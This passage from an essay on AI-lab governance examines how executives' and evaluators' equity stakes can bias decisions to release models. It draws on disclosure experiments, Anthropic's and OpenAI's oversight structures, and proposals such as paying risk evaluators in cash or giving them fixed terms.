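| An accurate estimate | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, ending up an average of $6.02 below their adviser's suggestion, compared with $3.35 for those who did not know. But advisers whose conflict was disclosed raised their suggestions by $4.00, which more than offset the extra $2.67 discount. Overall, disclosure helped the advisers but not the estimators it was meant to protect.

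Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. Some may have expected the estimators to discount their advice and inflated it to compensate. Others may have felt that it was acceptable to mislead a listener who had been warned. The second reason is more worrying for a lab, because an executive who has disclosed her shares might feel that she has dealt with the problem.

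Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser admitted a conflict, yet became more likely to follow the advice, because refusing it would have looked like an accusation. The pressure eased when a third party disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

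Later experiments identified conditions in which disclosure helps. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it, and their advice improved. In another study, Sah found that disclosure could reduce bias where advisers had a strong professional norm of putting clients first, apparently by reminding them of that norm. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found that disclosure worked better when recipients of the advice could penalize a biased adviser.

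These were mostly short experiments with strangers, and a lab executive has a public reputation to protect. Still, the conditions that made disclosure useful are largely absent when a lab publishes a risk report. A patient who learns of her doctor's consulting fees can see another doctor, but a member of the public who learns of an executive's shares can't choose who decides whether the model is safe. Disclosure would be more useful to a board or a regulator with the power to act on it. Anthropic's policy does not include the approvers' financial stakes in its list of what risk reports must contain.

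### Anthropic's rule for outsiders

Anthropic already has a strict conflict-of-interest rule, but it applies to outside reviewers. An organization that reviews one of Anthropic's risk reports may not have a financial interest in the company, and neither may the individual reviewers or anyone above them in the organization. These people also may not have a relative, romantic partner or housemate at Anthropic. Anthropic also wants reviewers who have reasons to be candid, and it would avoid, for example, a team that depends entirely on AI companies for its revenue and success.

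Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would fail this test both because he owns many shares in the company and because his sister Daniela is its president. The policy has no comparable rule for him or for the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains something like recusal for complaints. Staff can report suspected violations of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, among others. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member, so Anthropic evidently recognizes that people should not be the only judges of their own conduct.

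Company law does little to fill the gap. Nasdaq, which lists Anthropic's shares, requires companies to have a code of conduct covering conflicts of interest. Such codes mainly address executives whose interests differ from the company's, such as one who wants to give a contract to her brother's firm. Owning the company's shares usually counts in an executive's favor, since she then gains and loses along with the other shareholders.

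Under the public benefit corporation law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, a director's shares do not by themselves create a conflict of interest when she balances profit against the public benefit. This provision protects directors from lawsuits that almost any of them could otherwise face, but it has no bearing on whether owning shares would affect how a director weighs a safety test.

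### Shares and votes at Anthropic

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic completed its initial public offering on November 20 at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, each co-founder's holding was worth about $20 billion.

The co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. A co-founder who had already done so would still own about $4 billion in shares, and would lose $400 million instead of $2 billion if the share price fell 10%. The pledge greatly reduces what a co-founder can personally gain from a release, but the remaining stake is enormous by the standards of any court.

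The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have the most formal independence. They hold no equity, and Anthropic pays them only for their time and service. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares, the trustees can elect and remove a majority of the board. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that this majority is four of the seven directors.

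The co-founders control most other shareholder votes through a special share that carries 50.1% of the voting power on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. They hold it through a company they own together, and it expires after 90 days with fewer than three of them remaining in that company. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the co-founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust. If he is right, equity holders can ultimately overrule trustees who were chosen because they own no equity.

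The special share pays no dividends and has no other economic value, so the founders' control no longer depends on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg calculates that a co-founder could give away 98% of their shares and still keep a say in the controlling vote. Founders often resist selling because they fear losing control to investors who care less about the company's mission, but that is now a weak reason for Anthropic's founders to keep their shares.

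None of this moves the decision about a particular model to people without a stake. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on such questions. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board has a safety and risk committee, currently made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and the former White House official Chris Liddell. But directors, unlike the trustees, may have a financial stake, since American companies commonly pay directors partly in shares.

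### OpenAI's safety committee

When OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member. That September, the company made it an independent committee of the board, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The committee could delay a release until OpenAI had addressed its concerns. Altman left the committee when it became independent, so he no longer helped supervise his own safety decisions.

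He or a designate still makes the decisions themselves. The change is like barring a judge from hearing appeals against her own rulings, which is useful but still lets her rule on a company whose shares she owns.

OpenAI has since strengthened the committee, which now belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, the commercial company's controlling body. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can stop a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker notes that Kolter sits only on the foundation's board, while many of its other directors also sit on the company's board.

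However, the foundation owns 26% of the commercial company, so its charitable budget depends on OpenAI's success. Section 208 counts the finances of any organization that an official serves as a director, so even Kolter would have a conflict by that standard. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, said of the directors who sit on both boards that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

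### What Paul Christiano steps back from

In September 2026, OpenAI's foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that evaluates frontier models. He is a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial company, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* described him as joining both boards.

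According to a footnote to the OpenAI Foundation announcement, Christiano will recuse himself in his government job from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models. The footnote does not limit his work at OpenAI, where he can take part in overseeing the safety of its models.

His recusal protects the government's decisions from his ties to OpenAI. Section 208 would probably have required at least part of it, since he is a director of a foundation with a large stake in the company. He may have given up all model evaluations because recusing himself only from OpenAI's would have left him evaluating its competitors' models.

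It does not address any stake he might have in OpenAI's success. The foundation did not say in its announcement whether he still owns equity from his years as an employee. If he does, selling it would be a simple way to make his position on the committee more credible.

Each recusal can also leave a noticeable gap, because so few experts are available. Evaluating frontier models was part of Christiano's work for the government, and few people are as qualified to do it. He had already given up one oversight role in April 2024, when he left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to join the government. Jason Matheny, who like Christiano was an original trustee, had left a few months earlier to avoid possible conflicts with the policy work of the RAND Corporation, which he runs.

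A lab could use more of its insiders' knowledge if it recused them only from the final decision. They would present evidence and answer questions, and someone without a stake would decide. This would be looser than Section 208, which forbids even advice, and insiders could still influence the outcome by choosing what to present. But Li's study of medical grants is a reason not to exclude them completely.

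### Paying risk evaluators in cash

In 2024, a writer on an online forum suggested that AI labs use cash instead of equity to pay the staff who are supposed to raise the alarm about dangerous models. Labs pay nearly all their staff partly in equity, so an evaluator who raises the alarm could lose a great deal of money. The change would not require anyone to recuse themselves from a decision.

Anthropic could afford to replace equity with cash for the staff who evaluate risks. One commenter estimated that a mid-level engineer or researcher at a large lab earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity. At that rate, replacing the equity with cash would cost roughly $600 million a year for a thousand employees. But only a small share of staff evaluate risks, and for 50 people it would cost about $30 million. Even if salaries have risen several times over since the estimate,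 that is a small fraction of Anthropic's revenue, which was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Mowshowitz.

Deciding who counts as a risk evaluator is hard. If the term covers only the people who run tests, the executives who make the final decision can keep their shares. If it covers everyone whose opinion affects a release, it could include much of the company. Defining the term would at least force a lab to specify who makes these decisions, which Google DeepMind has not done in its public framework.

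Paying evaluators in cash could also make them less effective. Colleagues may listen more readily to someone who is paid the same way and will lose money along with them, and may treat an evaluator who is paid differently as an outsider. The proposal's supporters reply that a lab should act on evidence of danger regardless of what the evaluator owns. The commenter who raised this objection agreed in principle but did not expect real labs to work that well. He still thought labs should pay risk evaluators in cash.

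Another commenter suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and greatly improved the world. This would reward an evaluator for the right outcome. But someone would have to decide when that outcome had been reached, and an evaluator who needed money sooner might still prefer a lab that paid in ordinary shares.

### Carlsmith's decision to keep his equity for now

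When a reader asked why he felt comfortable taking equity in Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed that it created a real conflict of interest. It could bias his judgment, and it could also let him benefit from a choice that was bad for the world. He thought this applied especially to the company's leaders, who have the most equity and the most influence.

He weighed this against the good he could do by donating the money, as well as his own security, his family and his freedom to leave or to pay for his own projects. He acknowledged that some of these reasons were selfish. He planned to accept the equity "for now", keep discussing it with colleagues and friends, and give it up later if his role or his view of the drawbacks changed.

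Carlsmith also distinguished several policies that people tend to confuse. A lab could pay everyone in cash, or pay only its safety staff in cash while keeping their total pay the same. If it did neither, safety staff could earn less than their colleagues, either because the lab set their pay lower or because people expected them to turn down equity. He worried that lower pay would draw strong researchers who care about both safety and money into making models more capable instead. This is a good objection to relying on personal sacrifice, but not to paying safety staff the same amount in cash.

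The weak point in his plan is that he will decide whether to give up the equity while he still owns it, and he may have more at stake by then. He could reduce this problem by listing in advance the changes that would lead him to sell, such as gaining a say over releases, and giving the list to someone outside the company. He might also have to sell other investments, because he already owned shares in public companies whose value depends on AI.

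The donations that equity makes possible are a serious reason to accept it. According to an Anthropic employee, the company matches early employees' gifts three to one on up to half of their equity, and later employees' gifts one to one on up to a quarter. An early employee with $10 million in equity who gave away half could send $20 million to charity, including the match. If she had refused the equity, charities would have received none of that money.

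But Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so once any restrictions on sales by employees have ended, she can donate her shares to a charity that sells them immediately. Neither she nor the charity would then have a stake in the price of those shares. If she waits because she expects the price to rise, the charity may end up with more, but she keeps a reason to want the company to succeed.

### Jacob Coxon and the value of a costly warning

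Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned after four months over his concerns about AI. Employees receive no equity until they have stayed six months, so he left without any. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios' *Scoop*. He wrote in his public resignation post that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views.

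Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, since he would gain little from making Anthropic's products seem powerful. It is weaker evidence that he is right about the danger, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race could lead it to do so later.

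He had not given up every financial stake, because he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. If his resignation harmed only Anthropic, he might gain as a shareholder in its competitor. But his warning was about the whole industry, so acting on it would probably reduce the value of his OpenAI equity as well.

Coxon's case illustrates the best argument against paying evaluators in cash, which is that they would have less to give up when they warned people. Colleagues may find a warning especially persuasive if the speaker can tell them that a delay would cost her as much as it would cost them.

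However, equity also makes warnings less likely, which is partly why they are more credible when they come. Some evaluators with shares will see a worrying result, sincerely find it unconvincing, and give no warning. A lab needs sound judgments about every model it tests, not just a credible warning on the rare occasion when someone is willing to lose money by giving one. The case for paying in cash instead of equity therefore seems stronger for people whose main job is to assess risk. Other employees could keep their equity, and their objections would still carry extra weight because objecting could cost them money.

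### Salary and status

An evaluator who owns no shares in the lab can still lose her job, and Carlsmith pointed out that someone paid in cash may avoid making trouble to protect her salary. Unlike lab employees, US federal judges are protected against this pressure. They keep their posts for life unless Congress removes them for misconduct, and Congress cannot cut their pay while they serve.

A lab could offer a limited version by appointing its senior risk evaluators for several years, letting only the board dismiss them, and paying their salaries to the end of the term even if the board removed them early. The main drawback is that the lab would find it harder to replace a poor evaluator. Evaluators who hoped for a second term might also become more accommodating toward the end of the first, so a single long term would work better.

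Status is harder to remove than salary. A trustee or evaluator may enjoy being close to important decisions and fear losing that access. Some also believe that their company is doing enormous good. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said that people in the Silicon Valley "bubble" really think their work is for the good of humanity. Divestment can't remove that belief, and a lab that excluded everyone who held it would have few people left to consult.
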